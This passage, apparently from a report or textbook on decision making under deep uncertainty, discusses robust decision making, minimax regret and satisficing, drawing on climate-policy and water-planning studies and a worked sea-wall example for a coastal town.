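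where $P$ is the expected performance, $C$ is the expected cost, and $V_P$ and $V_C$ measure how uncertain the agent is about each. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, for an agent who cares only about cost, to 1, for one who cares only about performance, and $\lambda$ is the agent's aversion to risk.

In the model, gas initially costs $8 per gigajoule and low-emission energy costs $19. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remote factory would get a performance of 150 from solar panels and 100 from gas. Ignoring risk, it chooses gas if its $\alpha$ is 0.5 (3.5 against 2.8) and solar if its $\alpha$ is 0.8 (31 against 26). If it buys the panels, other agents benefit too, because the price of panels falls as more people use them and the neighbours can ask how well they work. The factory has no reason to count these benefits when it decides, so there may be too few early adopters without a subsidy.

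The model had over 40 parameters, many of them little more than guesses. Robalino and Lempert gave each one a plausible range rather than a probability distribution, and accepted only combinations of values for which the model reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also rejected any combination in which a new technology took less than 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market, since no energy technology had ever spread that fast. An evolutionary search found 1,611 combinations that met these conditions. Yearly emissions during the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 billion to over 30 billion tonnes of carbon across these combinations.

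They compared three strategies, all of them adaptive:

- A carbon tax that starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5 percent a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy stops growing.
- A subsidy of 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends when the technology has half the market, or after 15 years if it has failed to reach a fifth.
- Both together.

They scored the strategies by regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

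Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 sets in a regression to find out which parameters most affected the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. The four with the largest effects were how fast the technology's cost falls with use, how much agents learn from each other, how much their preferences differ, and how strongly they dislike risk. The researchers added the damage from climate change as a fifth. They then ran the strategies over a grid of values for these five parameters and held the others at their averages, instead of calculating this regret for each set.

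The tax alone did best when agents were alike, learned little from each other, and the new technology did not get much cheaper with use. When these effects were more than negligible, combining it with a subsidy did better. Differences between agents mattered because they meant some buyers were already close to switching to the new technology. A subsidy helps these buyers in particular, whereas a tax raises costs for everyone. Robalino and Lempert found no case where the subsidy alone was a viable response to climate change.

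Adding a subsidy to the tax tended to be preferable to the tax alone except when agents were moderately risk-averse. Agents who hardly mind risk will adopt the new technology anyway, and the subsidy speeds this up cheaply. If agents strongly dislike risk, a few bad early experiences can delay adoption for years, so it is worth paying more to get it started.

Robalino and Lempert then calculated that a policy maker would prefer the combined strategy if they saw at least about a one-in-three chance that these social benefits of early adoption were important. They thought real conditions probably met this threshold. With varied and risk-averse buyers, for instance, the subsidy was worthwhile even if the cost of the new technology fell with use only a sixth as strongly as the cost of gas turbines had.

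Because the grid covered only five parameters, the researchers also searched the full range of futures for counterexamples. In roughly 5,000 trials, the tax alone performed best in new cases only where agents learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other trials, the results varied too much by chance to show which policy performed best. Many later studies could copy this search for counterexamples, which is the best alternative when testing every combination is impossible.

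The result still depends on the model. Robalino and Lempert admit that agents who question others at random are almost certainly a poor representation of how firms learn. In their earlier work, which based climate damage on each year's emissions instead of accumulated atmospheric carbon dioxide, the combined strategy did relatively less well. Their measure also stops in 2045, so it leaves out most of the later damage that either strategy would prevent.

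*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* (2020), a simulation study with several world regions, also found that a carbon tax does poorly by itself. When the regions did not coordinate, the tax was the most expensive policy in most futures. Cooperation through an international climate fund usually cut emissions faster, but it sometimes cost more than a comprehensive policy that each region pursued independently. In many futures, governments had to keep their policies in place for as long as 300 years, which few people would expect them to do.

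### Minimax regret across climate-economy models

Economists usually use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, to work out how fast to cut emissions. The best known is DICE, by William Nordhaus. Such a model can find the path of cuts that best balances the cost of cutting against the damage from warming, but different models give different paths. A government could pick one model or average several.

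Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, argue against averaging climate models' projections. Equal weighting implies that every model deserves the same trust, and there is no compelling reason to think so. Unequal weights are also hard to justify, because a model that reproduces the past climate well may not predict the future well, and the ranking of the models can change with the quantity used to judge them, such as temperature or rainfall.

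Manski and colleagues propose keeping the models separate and minimising the largest regret, which here is the extra cost of following the path that suits the wrong climate model. Maximin, by contrast, would make a government plan entirely around the model that projects the most warming. They illustrated their minimax-regret rule with a deliberately simple economic model and the six climate models mentioned earlier. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added a range of discount rates, and its results supported a rate of 2 percent, which is also the median answer in a survey of experts that Cai cites.

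These studies left much of the economics fixed. Dominitz and Manski point out that economists have generally chosen one type of function for the damage from warming and assumed it to be correct. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, vary the economics as well. Their procedure, published in July 2026, has four steps:

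1. Build 100 model structures from five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits (2050 or 2100), and five damage functions.
2. For each structure, find the path of emission cuts up to 2300 with the highest expected welfare. This gives 100 candidate policies.
3. Calculate the expected welfare of every policy in every structure, which fills a table of 10,000 entries.
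4. Convert the entries into regrets and choose a policy by the minimax regret rule.

The expected welfare of policy $l$ in structure $s$ is

$$W(l,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{L_t \ln c_t}{(1+\rho)^t}\right]$$

where $L_t$ is the world's population in year $t$, $c_t$ is average consumption per person, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, set at 0.5 percent a year. The logarithm means that losing a tenth of one's consumption counts the same for a rich generation as for a poor one. The expectation runs over numbers that are uncertain within a structure, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. For these, Rennels and colleagues accept published probability distributions. They therefore use probabilities inside each structure and none between structures.

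The winning policy eliminates net emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80 percent of the candidate policies take longer to reach net zero, and 30 percent don't reach it until after 2100. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all the candidates, it averages 2.6°C but can reach 5°C.

This policy is fast because cutting too little leads to much larger regrets than cutting too much. If the world emits about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than would be best, the average regret is about four times as large as if it emits 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as large.

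Rennels and colleagues also searched for the policy with the highest average welfare when all 100 structures have equal weight. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later, and they conclude that switching from expected welfare to regret speeds up the cuts. This comparison seems flawed, because average regret always ranks policies in the same order as average welfare, as the town's example showed. So when they picked the candidate with the smallest average regret, which reaches zero in 2050, they also picked the one with the highest average welfare. The slower policy wasn't among the 100 candidates because it came from a separate search over all feasible paths.

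Compared like for like among the 100 candidates, the two rules therefore give the same date. Under minimax regret, the removal of carbon dioxide after 2050 does come several decades earlier. To find out whether minimax regret also speeds up the cuts before 2050, Rennels and colleagues would have to search just as freely for the path with the smallest maximum regret.

One common objection to regret is weaker here. In the town example, a councillor could change the winner by proposing relocation, because the new option raised the standard against which the others were measured. Here the candidates already include the best path for every structure, so adding another path can't raise that standard. Adding or removing a structure can still change the winner.

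The choice of damage functions matters most. In four of the five, warming reduces output in the year it occurs. In the fifth, which Marshall Burke and colleagues published in 2015, warming reduces economic growth, so the losses build up over time. The 20 structures with this function account for most of the highest regrets. An economist who doesn't believe in lasting effects on growth would leave those 20 out, and minimax regret might then pick a slower path.

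Rennels and colleagues also had to modify the growth function, the most influential part of the analysis, before they could use it. Far enough into the future, it implied that warming would make cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be. They chose their own limit on the gain, 500 percent of a country's output, whereas some earlier work had used 100 percent.

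The ensemble covers the cost of cutting emissions less thoroughly than it covers damage. Both versions of the cost model come from DICE and differ only in when net removal becomes possible. The basic costs vary within each structure, but the method averages over them. Suppose cutting too fast would cause a regret of 10 if clean energy turned out cheap and 90 if it turned out expensive, and both outcomes were equally likely. The minimax rule would use the average regret of 50. If cheap and expensive energy were separate structures, it would use 90. More varied cost models might therefore make fast cuts look riskier. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cost functions to choose from.

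Other omissions probably have the opposite effect. The study mostly leaves out tipping points, beyond which part of the climate system changes irreversibly. Cai reports that in earlier work with Lenton and Lontzek, including five interacting tipping points raised the estimated social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide nearly eightfold.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a higher discount rate. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the rate rises from about 2.5 percent under their main assumptions to 4 percent, which halves the present value of damage fifty years from now. Most candidate policies became slower, but the winning policy was still a fast one, and cutting too little still caused larger regrets than cutting too much.

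All the candidates are fixed schedules. A real government could slow down in 2040 if damage turned out to be mild or clean energy expensive, which would lower the regret from starting fast. It could also speed up after a slow start, but it couldn't easily remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Rennels and colleagues leave this kind of learning for later research.

### Whether the method leads to better decisions

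The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Gong and colleagues (2017), which Lempert summarises. Participants managed a fishery with several conflicting goals and many options, only 5 percent of which held up in the worst cases. Some used software that showed scenarios, and others used software that showed forecasts. Those who saw scenarios paid more attention to the worse cases and chose robust options more often.

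This result shows that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. That is unsurprising, since one group had a clearer view of the bad futures. It does not show that that group chose better, because an option that survives the worst case may perform much worse in ordinary years. The participants received a finished tool, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rest of RDM, such as agreeing on a model or revising the options.

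Reports from real projects mostly concern how people reacted. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped the agency in the Inland Empire win support for its plan, even from people who doubted climate change. This is believable, because under a plan with regular reviews, doubters only have to agree on what to do if a shortage appears. They also report that many other water agencies have begun to use the method. But RAND is describing its own work, and agencies can adopt a method because it is persuasive or fashionable without getting better results from it.

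Better outcomes are much harder to demonstrate. In the town's five-state table, building no new defences beats the moderate wall in three states. If the severe futures are rare, most towns that build the wall will seem to have wasted their money, even if the wall was the right decision. A fair test would have to follow many agencies, with and without RDM, for long enough to include some serious droughts or floods. It would also have to account for the possibility that well-run agencies are more likely to try RDM.

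A more modest test is possible in the Inland Empire, whose 2005 plan ran to 2030. Researchers will soon be able to check whether the three dangerous conditions occurred and what happened to costs. If all three occurred and costs stayed under control, that would be evidence for the method, though the agency might have noticed the dry years and changed course without RAND's help.

For now, RDM is supported mainly by the reasoning behind it and by evidence that it changes what people consider. That is enough to justify using it when the analysis costs a small fraction of the project being decided on, such as a reservoir, because the study then needs to prevent a serious mistake only occasionally to pay for itself.

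### Cost, data and expertise

The MEDIATION Project lists heavy demands for data, computing power and expert knowledge among the main weaknesses of a full RDM study. Analysts need a working simulation model, ranges for every uncertain input, and enough of the stakeholders' time to agree on both. Without probabilities, the results also depend more on what participants consider plausible.

A lack of data or computing power can affect a study's conclusions. In the Inland Empire, RAND had no good cost figures for the alternatives, so it listed them by how difficult they would be to carry out. The agency could see that one plan failed in fewer futures than another, but not what each avoided failure would cost. Robalino and Lempert cut their grid to five parameters, partly because running every combination would have taken too long and partly because nobody could have made sense of the results.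 Rennels and colleagues kept their policies fixed for similar reasons. Faster computers have done more to shorten running times than to make the results easier to interpret.

These demands are likely to be hardest for poorer countries to meet, since they often have shorter records of rainfall and river flow and fewer specialists to build models. These countries may also have the most to gain, because a plan based on a single forecast is especially risky where climate models disagree about rainfall, as they do in Ethiopia. But if foreign consultants build the model and take it home, the local agency can't rerun it when conditions change, as an adaptive plan requires.

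For agencies with little money, the MEDIATION Project suggests a lighter version of robust decision making that tests a plan only against a wide range of climate projections. This needs far fewer runs and can use results in physical units, such as litres of water, so agencies don't have to put a price on a wetland. But it can miss failures with other causes. The East Suffolk and Essex study, which took this approach, left out polluted groundwater, deteriorating boreholes and leaking pipes.

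Lempert recommends the full method for problems that combine deep uncertainty with a complex system and many ways to hedge. When people agree on the probabilities, ordinary risk analysis is simpler and works well. The coastal town, with three policies and four uncertain numbers, could do most of its calculations in a spreadsheet and spend the money it saves on a better survey of its seafront.

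## Whether the ensemble hides a judgement of probability

RDM analysts compare policies without first agreeing on how likely different futures are. The main objection to their method is that they assign probabilities anyway, by choosing which states of the world to simulate and counting each one equally.

The town's five-state table shows how this happens. Policy A (no new defences) has the highest mean net benefit, at €55 million, compared with €51 million for C, the moderate wall. If the analysts had sampled two severe states with identical results instead of one, A's mean would fall to €40.8 million and C's to €43.3 million, so C would rank first. The extra state would raise the weight of severe conditions from a fifth to a third without any new evidence about the sea.

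The satisficing share has the same problem. It can be written as

$$S(l) = \sum_s w(s)\,u(l,s)$$

where $u(l,s)$ is 1 if the policy passes in state $s$ and 0 if it fails, and every weight $w(s)$ equals $1/n$. This is the formula for expected utility, with equal weights in place of probabilities. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, makes the same point about the mean and the satisficing share, and calls the claim that robustness avoids probabilities "at best, incomplete".

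Changing the weights on the states generally changes the scores but not always the ranking. If the severe state is counted twice, the share of states in which C yields at least 25 million falls from 80 to 67 percent. But A, B and C never swap places on this score, whatever the weights, because for any two of them, at any threshold, one passes in every state where the other does. Weights can change the ranking when each of two policies passes in a state where the other fails. If the council adds policy D, which moves the seafront inland, and sets the threshold at 75 million, A passes in states 1 to 3 and D only in state 5, the severe one. With equal weights, A scores 60 percent and D 20, but D would score higher than A if the severe state had more than 43 percent of the weight and the others shared the rest equally.

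In 1972, Rosenhead and two colleagues pointed out that their robustness score, the share of acceptable end points still reachable after a first step, is equivalent to Laplace's equal weighting if acceptable end points have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that RDM inherits this feature, because exactly one state of the world will turn out to be real and weights over the states therefore behave just like a probability distribution. They find it hard to see how analysts who count states can avoid the objection.

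### Bringing probabilities in at the end

One reply is that a weight need not express a belief. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two uses of probability. The first is to state a fact about the world, for example that climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5°C than 4.5°C. The second is to summarise results, for example that one policy does better than another on average if every scenario has equal weight. Such a summary can be correct even if nobody believes the weights, but decision makers may mistake it for a forecast.

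The town can guard against this by reporting which weights would change the winner, as it did with its first table. Let $p$ be the probability of the severe state, and let the other four states share the rest equally. The mean net benefits, in millions of euros, are then

$$E(A) = 76.25 - 106.25p, \qquad E(B) = 30, \qquad E(C) = 62.5 - 57.5p$$

A has the best mean if $p$ is below about 28 percent, C from there to about 57 percent, and B above that. Counting the severe state twice raised $p$ from 20 to 33 percent, which moved the best mean from A to C.

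These figures still assume that the other four states have equal weight. If state 4 gets half of the remaining weight and states 1 to 3 share the other half, C overtakes A at about 11 percent instead of 28. Once $p$ exceeds 42 percent, C has a better mean than A however the remaining weight is divided. The break-even points also depend on the list of options. If it includes relocation, and the other four states again have equal weight, C is best from 28 to 38 percent and D above that, so the high wall never has the best mean.

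In *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014) show how RDM analysts bring in evidence about likelihood at the end of an analysis. They reworked the economic analysis of a 2006 World Bank project to repair a Turkish power plant that burned lignite, a low-grade coal. They compared the repair with four kinds of new plant in 500 futures, sampled uniformly over seven uncertainties. The repaired plant produced the cheapest electricity in 269 futures, and its rate of return fell short of the Bank's 12 percent target in 99. Bonzanigo and Kalra insist that these shares of the futures, 54 and 20 percent, are not probabilities.

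They then searched for the conditions that produced the bad results. The return was usually too low when electricity sold for less than 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and lignite cost more than $6.30 a ton. A new gas plant was usually cheaper when the price of a ton of lignite was more than 4.5 percent of the price of a thousand cubic metres of gas.

They did not ask how plausible such conditions were until this point. The original analysis had assumed lignite at $6.05, or 2.8 percent of the gas price. But in 2004, when the mine was producing far below capacity, its lignite sold for $11.46, which would be 5.2 percent of the same gas price. The danger was therefore real, although the project also included a mine upgrade meant to keep costs down.

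This is a better use of evidence than the original appraisal, which varied a few inputs one at a time and concluded that the repaired plant would be cheapest "under any scenario". But Bonzanigo and Kalra still take the counts to show that the repair meets its goals under a wider range of assumptions than the other plants do, and the width of that range depends on the sampling. The two conditions for a low return cover about 20 percent of the space they sampled for those inputs. If they had sampled electricity prices only up to 8 cents instead of 10, the figure would have been about 30 percent, and the repair would have failed more often. The failure conditions are the more reliable result because a reader can compare them with the evidence without using the counts.

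Lempert and his co-authors conceded in 2004 that choosing the models and input ranges is subjective, but argued that their approach gives analysts a better incentive. An analyst whose job is to reduce uncertainty may be tempted to understate it, whereas one looking for a policy's weaknesses has a reason to consider more futures. That seems right, but a wider range isn't neutral either, since widening it changed which wall the town chose in the earlier sampling example.

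### Scores that need no weights

If the analysts included the severe state a hundred times, B would still be best under maximin and C under minimax regret, because duplicate states don't affect these criteria. They can affect percentiles, however. With one extra copy of the severe state, the policy with the best second-worst result changes from C to B.

However, both rules depend on which states are in the sample. If the analysts leave out the severe state as too implausible, maximin switches from B to C, and minimax regret from C to A. Leaving it out is still a judgement of likelihood, though an all-or-nothing one. The Bureau of Reclamation made this kind of judgement when it removed very wet flow sequences from its Colorado River ensemble.

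Maximin can also be interpreted in terms of probability. A policy's worst result equals the lowest mean it could have under any assignment of probabilities, because the least favourable assignment puts all the weight on the state where the policy does worst. A council that uses maximin therefore acts as if it couldn't rule out a probability of 1 for the severe state. Suppose scientists established that the probability was only 1 percent. If the other states were equally likely, A would have a mean of about 75 million, C 62 million and B 30 million. Maximin would still select B, and minimax regret would still select C. The new evidence could change these choices only if the council dropped the severe state altogether.

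### The Bayesian case

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which people can hold about a one-off event and revise as they learn more. They object that RDM wastes information, because there is nearly always some evidence about likelihood. The town has tide records, physical limits on how fast ice can melt, and forecasts from several models. An oceanographer who can't say whether a two-metre rise by 2100 has a 5 or an 8 percent chance may still be sure that it is less likely than a half-metre rise. Uniform sampling discards this knowledge, as it did in the earlier example of climate sensitivity.

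Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, objects to the term "deep uncertainty". Writers often trace it to Frank Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight meant subjective probability and expected scientists to find ways to quantify it. Cooke argues that people now often invoke deep uncertainty to prevent quantification. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the more practical objection that risk managers can't set priorities without probabilities, a position Doss-Gollin contrasts with Lempert's. A town that can afford only one project has to decide whether to spend the money on floods, droughts or fires, and a list of the conditions under which each would be disastrous isn't enough to decide.

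Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, have recently tried to estimate the missing probabilities for climate change. They object that investors and regulators can't properly assess risks with the standard climate scenarios, which generally come without probabilities. One of their two methods uses 5,905 estimates, from 207 studies, of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The other, maximum entropy, selects the probability distribution that adds the least information to a few stated constraints. The two methods gave consistent results, with median warming of 2.8 to 2.9°C by 2100, a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance of exceeding 3°C, and a very low chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

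Thousands of estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because many economists use the same few models. We can also infer little about future temperatures from an estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide without assuming how far governments will act on it. Even so, a reader can see and dispute these assumptions. If all we know about an input is its range, the maximum-entropy distribution is the uniform one, which RDM analysts usually sample from. This is awkward for RDM, because a Bayesian can describe the usual sample as draws from the prior of someone who knows only the range.

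### A house in Norfolk

In 2023, Doss-Gollin and Klaus Keller proposed a compromise in which analysts first explore a large ensemble, then apply several explicit probability distributions to the same runs. They tried this on a hypothetical $200,000 house in Norfolk, Virginia, whose owner must decide whether and how far to raise it to protect it from floods over 70 years. Their sea-level rise simulations came from four physical models, each run under four emissions pathways.

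To weight the runs, they put them in order of sea-level rise. If $x_j$ is the rise in run $j$, and $F(x)$ is the probability somebody gives to a rise of at most $x$, the run gets the weight

$$w_j = F\!\left(\frac{x_j + x_{j+1}}{2}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{x_{j-1} + x_j}{2}\right)$$

Each run stands for all the values closer to it than to its neighbours. The lowest and highest runs also get whatever probability lies beyond them. Suppose the coastal town had only three runs, with rises of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 metres, and a councillor believed in the triangular distribution from the sampling example. The weights would be 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10. This method needs only the values of the runs, whereas Ciullo and colleagues had to know the distribution from which they drew their runs on the Po.

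Doss-Gollin and Keller compared three beliefs about sea-level rise from 2022 to 2100, with medians of 0.22, 0.55 and 1.21 metres. Raising their example house by six feet (1.8 metres) costs 73 percent of its value. Each dollar spent prevents about $0.70 of damage under the slow-rise belief, close to $1 under the middle one, and about $1.25 under the fast one. Raising the house by a foot or two is a poor choice under all three, because most of the cost is fixed. They would advise the owner to raise it by roughly four to six feet or not at all.

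The weights also show what each belief assumes. The fast-rise belief puts most of its weight on one ice-sheet model, especially on that model's runs with the highest emissions. Some researchers consider emissions that high unlikely under current policies. An owner who doubts the model or the emissions can therefore discount the case for raising the house.

The probabilities didn't settle the decision, however. Doss-Gollin suggests calling an option robust only if it holds up under different probability distributions. By that standard, neither raising the house by six feet nor leaving it alone is robust, since each is the worse choice under one of the three beliefs. The researchers chose these beliefs for illustration, without consulting a panel of experts. They also describe each future by its total rise in sea level, but two futures with the same total can cause different damage if the sea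 rises early in one and late in the other.

### Ranges of probability

Perhaps the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, argue that climate uncertainty is hard to express as probabilities, which limits the value of the standard expected-utility approach. Tomassini, Plattner and colleagues (2010) calculated upper and lower probabilities that warming would exceed 2°C by 2100, instead of a single figure for each scenario.

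In his 2026 paper, Manski argues generally for reporting bounds. Weak assumptions can win wide agreement but usually yield only a range, and other researchers may dispute the exact answer that stronger assumptions give. He thinks scientists and the public reward exact answers too much, and calls the resulting temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". He argues that scientists who want people to trust their knowledge should admit its limits.

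Suppose the town's experts agree only that the severe state has a probability between 10 and 40 percent, and the other four states again share the rest equally:

| Policy | Mean if $p$ is 10% | Mean if $p$ is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A: no new defences | 65.6 | 33.8 |
| B: high wall | 30 | 30 |
| C: moderate wall | 56.8 | 39.5 |

The council can drop B, because C has a better mean over the whole range. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2016), in *Finding common ground when experts disagree*, call this idea belief dominance and use it to produce a set of good options instead of a single recommendation. Here the set is A and C. The council needs another rule to choose between them, and the result depends on which rule it uses. C is better if the council compares the policies' lowest means, but A is better, by 49.7 to 48.1 million, if it averages each policy's lowest and highest means. A rule that accepts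 any policy with the best mean somewhere in the range allows both, and a rule that requires the best mean throughout allows neither.

Mogensen and Thorstad find all these rules unsatisfactory because they give too much influence to one or two distributions. They trace the appeal of robustness to the idea that a policy should do well under more of the distributions the evidence allows. But it isn't obvious how to count these distributions, since there are infinitely many probabilities between 10 and 40 percent.

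Martin Starr, whose work inspired the satisficing share, answered this in 1966 by considering every possible assignment of probabilities to the states, weighting them all equally, and choosing the policy that was best under the largest share of them. He thought this less arbitrary than Laplace's single distribution. Applied to $p$ alone, from 0 to 100 percent, his method selects B, which has the best mean over 43 percent of that range, compared with 28 percent each for A and C. But if every value of $p$ is equally likely, the overall probability of the severe state is 50 percent, at which C has the best mean. If the five states are equally likely, A has the best mean. Treating all possibilities equally can therefore lead to any of the three policies.

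The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that people who assign probabilities to different probabilities can average them into one. A council that regards every value from 10 to 40 percent as equally likely is in effect using 25 percent, at which A has the best mean. If the council only wants to maximise the mean, it can ignore the range and choose A.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one of the probabilities is correct and the council doesn't know which. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the right response is an equally vague belief. If they are right, no single figure between 10 and 40 percent is correct, so measuring how much of the range favours a policy isn't the same as assigning probabilities to the figures.

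They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and they point out that DMDU researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also works only for analysts who count probability distributions. Most RDM studies count states, and one of those will come true.

Even where the reply works, the council still has to decide which range to measure. On Starr's count, A is best over most of the range from 10 to 40 percent, but C is best over most of 20 to 40 percent. The reply may show that a measure of robustness isn't a hidden probability, but it doesn't show that it is any less arbitrary. Reporting which policies survive over the whole range seems safer, though even this depends on the limits of the range. If the experts raised the lower limit to 30 percent, A would drop out too.

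### Whose probabilities?

Another defence of RDM doesn't depend on whether the probabilities exist. Lempert and Schlesinger (2000), in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, accept that subjective probabilities can be meaningful and are sometimes the best basis for a decision. They object that Bayesian theory describes a single decision maker, whereas climate policy needs support from many people with different expectations and interests. Forecasts of the Kyoto Protocol's effect on the United States ranged from a loss of 3 percent of national income to a small gain, and Lempert and Schlesinger thought most of the difference came from assumptions that were all plausible.

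Ensembles don't remove this disagreement, since the parties can argue about input ranges instead. But the reply shows why averaging people's beliefs may not help. If one councillor gives the severe state a probability of 10 percent and another gives it 40, the average is 25 percent and A has the best mean, but the second councillor, who thinks C is better, has no reason to accept that result.

Lempert and Schlesinger proposed running the analysis under many sets of probabilities and looking for policies whose expected regret, the probability-weighted average of their regrets, is never large. For the two councillors, in millions of euros, it is:

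| Policy | Expected regret at 10% | Expected regret at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 | 26.3 |
| B | 45 | 30 |
| C | 18.3 | 20.5 |

C is a reasonable compromise, because neither councillor expects it to fall short by more than 20.5 million. The first councillor gives up about 9 million compared with A, and in return the second avoids a loss of about 6 million.

Doss-Gollin and Keller did something close to this 23 years later, so the two sides disagree less about calculations than about when to ask for beliefs. A Bayesian would first ask the town's experts for a full distribution over all the uncertain inputs. An RDM analyst would wait until the results show which beliefs affect the choice. Waiting usually saves work, since the experts may only have to judge whether the severe state is more or less likely than 28 percent. If they can't agree on that, simulating more futures won't help, and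 the town needs better evidence about the probability of severe floods.

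## Whether good enough in most futures is the right aim

Even if the councillors agree on how to count futures, they still need a reason to prefer the policy that does acceptably in the largest share of them. Philosophers call this preference robust satisficing, which for a finite ensemble means choosing the policy with the highest satisficing share.

The rule combines two ideas. Robustness means looking at the whole ensemble instead of a single forecast. Satisficing means asking whether a result is good enough instead of whether it is the best available. A council can accept either idea without the other. Suppose the town treats state 3 of its five-state table as the forecast and €40 million as good enough:

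| | Wants the best result | Wants a good enough result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the forecast | A | A or C |
| Looks at all five states | A (best in three) | C (good enough in four) |

Martin Starr's 1966 rule, which counts the probability assignments under which each policy is best, is robust without satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust optimising. They note that RDM's developers often contrast robustness with optimising, though the two are logically compatible. They also doubt that Herbert Simon's case for satisficing applies here. Simon described a person who saves effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. The town's analysts have already tested every policy, so settling for less than the best would save them no effort.

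### The case for the norm

According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind RDM is that a policy that is best under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other assumptions the evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected value anyway. But Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that under deep uncertainty "robustness may be preferable to optimality".

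This is a good argument against relying on a single guess. It doesn't show that a council should aim for "good enough", since minimax regret also takes account of many futures.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend the satisficing part more directly, using the example of a student choosing a college. The standard method is to rate each college on everything that matters, multiply each rating by its importance, and add up the results. But the ratings may be wrong, the student's interests may change, and nobody can predict whether the best professor will leave. Schwartz and colleagues therefore advise choosing the college that would remain satisfactory even if these estimates were badly wrong. If Brown University has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore College has one, Brown is the more robust choice, because the student could still study there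 if one left.

Schwartz and colleagues measure robustness as info-gap theory does, by how wrong an estimate can be, whereas RDM counts sampled states. They maintain that comparing the colleges involves no judgement of probability, but this seems doubtful. If Brown's three biologists were all about to retire and Swarthmore's had just arrived, Swarthmore would be safer. The number of departures a college can survive is a good guide only if departures are about equally likely at both.

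Simon recommended satisficing because people can't process enough information to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues argue that the necessary information often doesn't exist, so even a perfect reasoner should satisfice. A person saving for retirement, for example, could ask which investments will produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

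They also make a more modest argument that seems stronger. The differences between several excellent colleges may be too small to detect in advance, but some may be much better than others if things go wrong. Even a student who wants the best college could use robustness to choose between them.

### What a threshold leaves out

The retirement example also shows the norm's main weakness, which is that it ignores how far a result falls short. A saver who nearly succeeds, ending up with $990,000, counts as a failure just as much as one who ends up with nothing. Thorstad (2025), in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, accepts that info-gap analysts disregard how unsatisfactory a result is, even if they care about the difference.

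A policy can meet its target in almost every state and still be a terrible choice. Suppose the council requires a yield of at least €40 million and tests two new walls in 100 states. The first wall yields €45 million in 99 states, but in the last it collapses and the town loses €5 billion. The second yields €45 million in 98 states and €39 million in the other two. A rule that favours the policy that is good enough in the most states would pick the first wall, by 99 to 98. The council could also set a lower limit that no policy may breach in any state, but that would add a worst-case rule, and the result would depend on which extreme states the analysts had included.

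The norm also doesn't distinguish between results above the threshold. If two walls pass in every state, they tie, even if one yields 10 million more in each. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating a high pass rate as necessary but not sufficient, so that the council can choose between tied policies on other grounds. This breaks ties, but the council would still choose the wall that collapses, because no other wall matches its pass rate.

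Another objection is that the norm is just optimising under a different name, since the council maximises a robustness score. Schwartz and colleagues agree that the student is still maximising confidence in a good enough outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this sense of "maximising" harmless. Someone who compares two flats by counting the features on which each is better also maximises a number, but few people would call that optimising.

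A critic could add robustness to the utility function and maximise expected utility as usual. Schwartz and colleagues reply that confidence in a result isn't part of the result: "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence". They also point out that the enlarged utility function would rest on estimates that may be wrong, so it would still make sense to ask how large an error the decision could tolerate.

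Neither reply settles how much expected benefit a council should give up for more robustness. The norm is extreme on this point, because it values meeting the threshold in one more future over any number of euros above the threshold.

Schwartz and colleagues add that, under certain conditions, a more robust option is also more likely to turn out satisfactory. Where those conditions hold, the norm has a clear justification, but one that relies on probability, which the norm was supposed to do without.

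### Futures as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to explain why a council might prefer satisficing to robust optimising. They imagine a committee in which each member holds a different probability distribution consistent with the evidence. Under plurality voting, each member votes for the policy with the highest expected value under their distribution, which corresponds to Starr's rule. Under approval voting, each member votes for every policy whose expected value is good enough, which corresponds to robust satisficing. The same comparison works if each voter represents a state of the world instead of a probability distribution.

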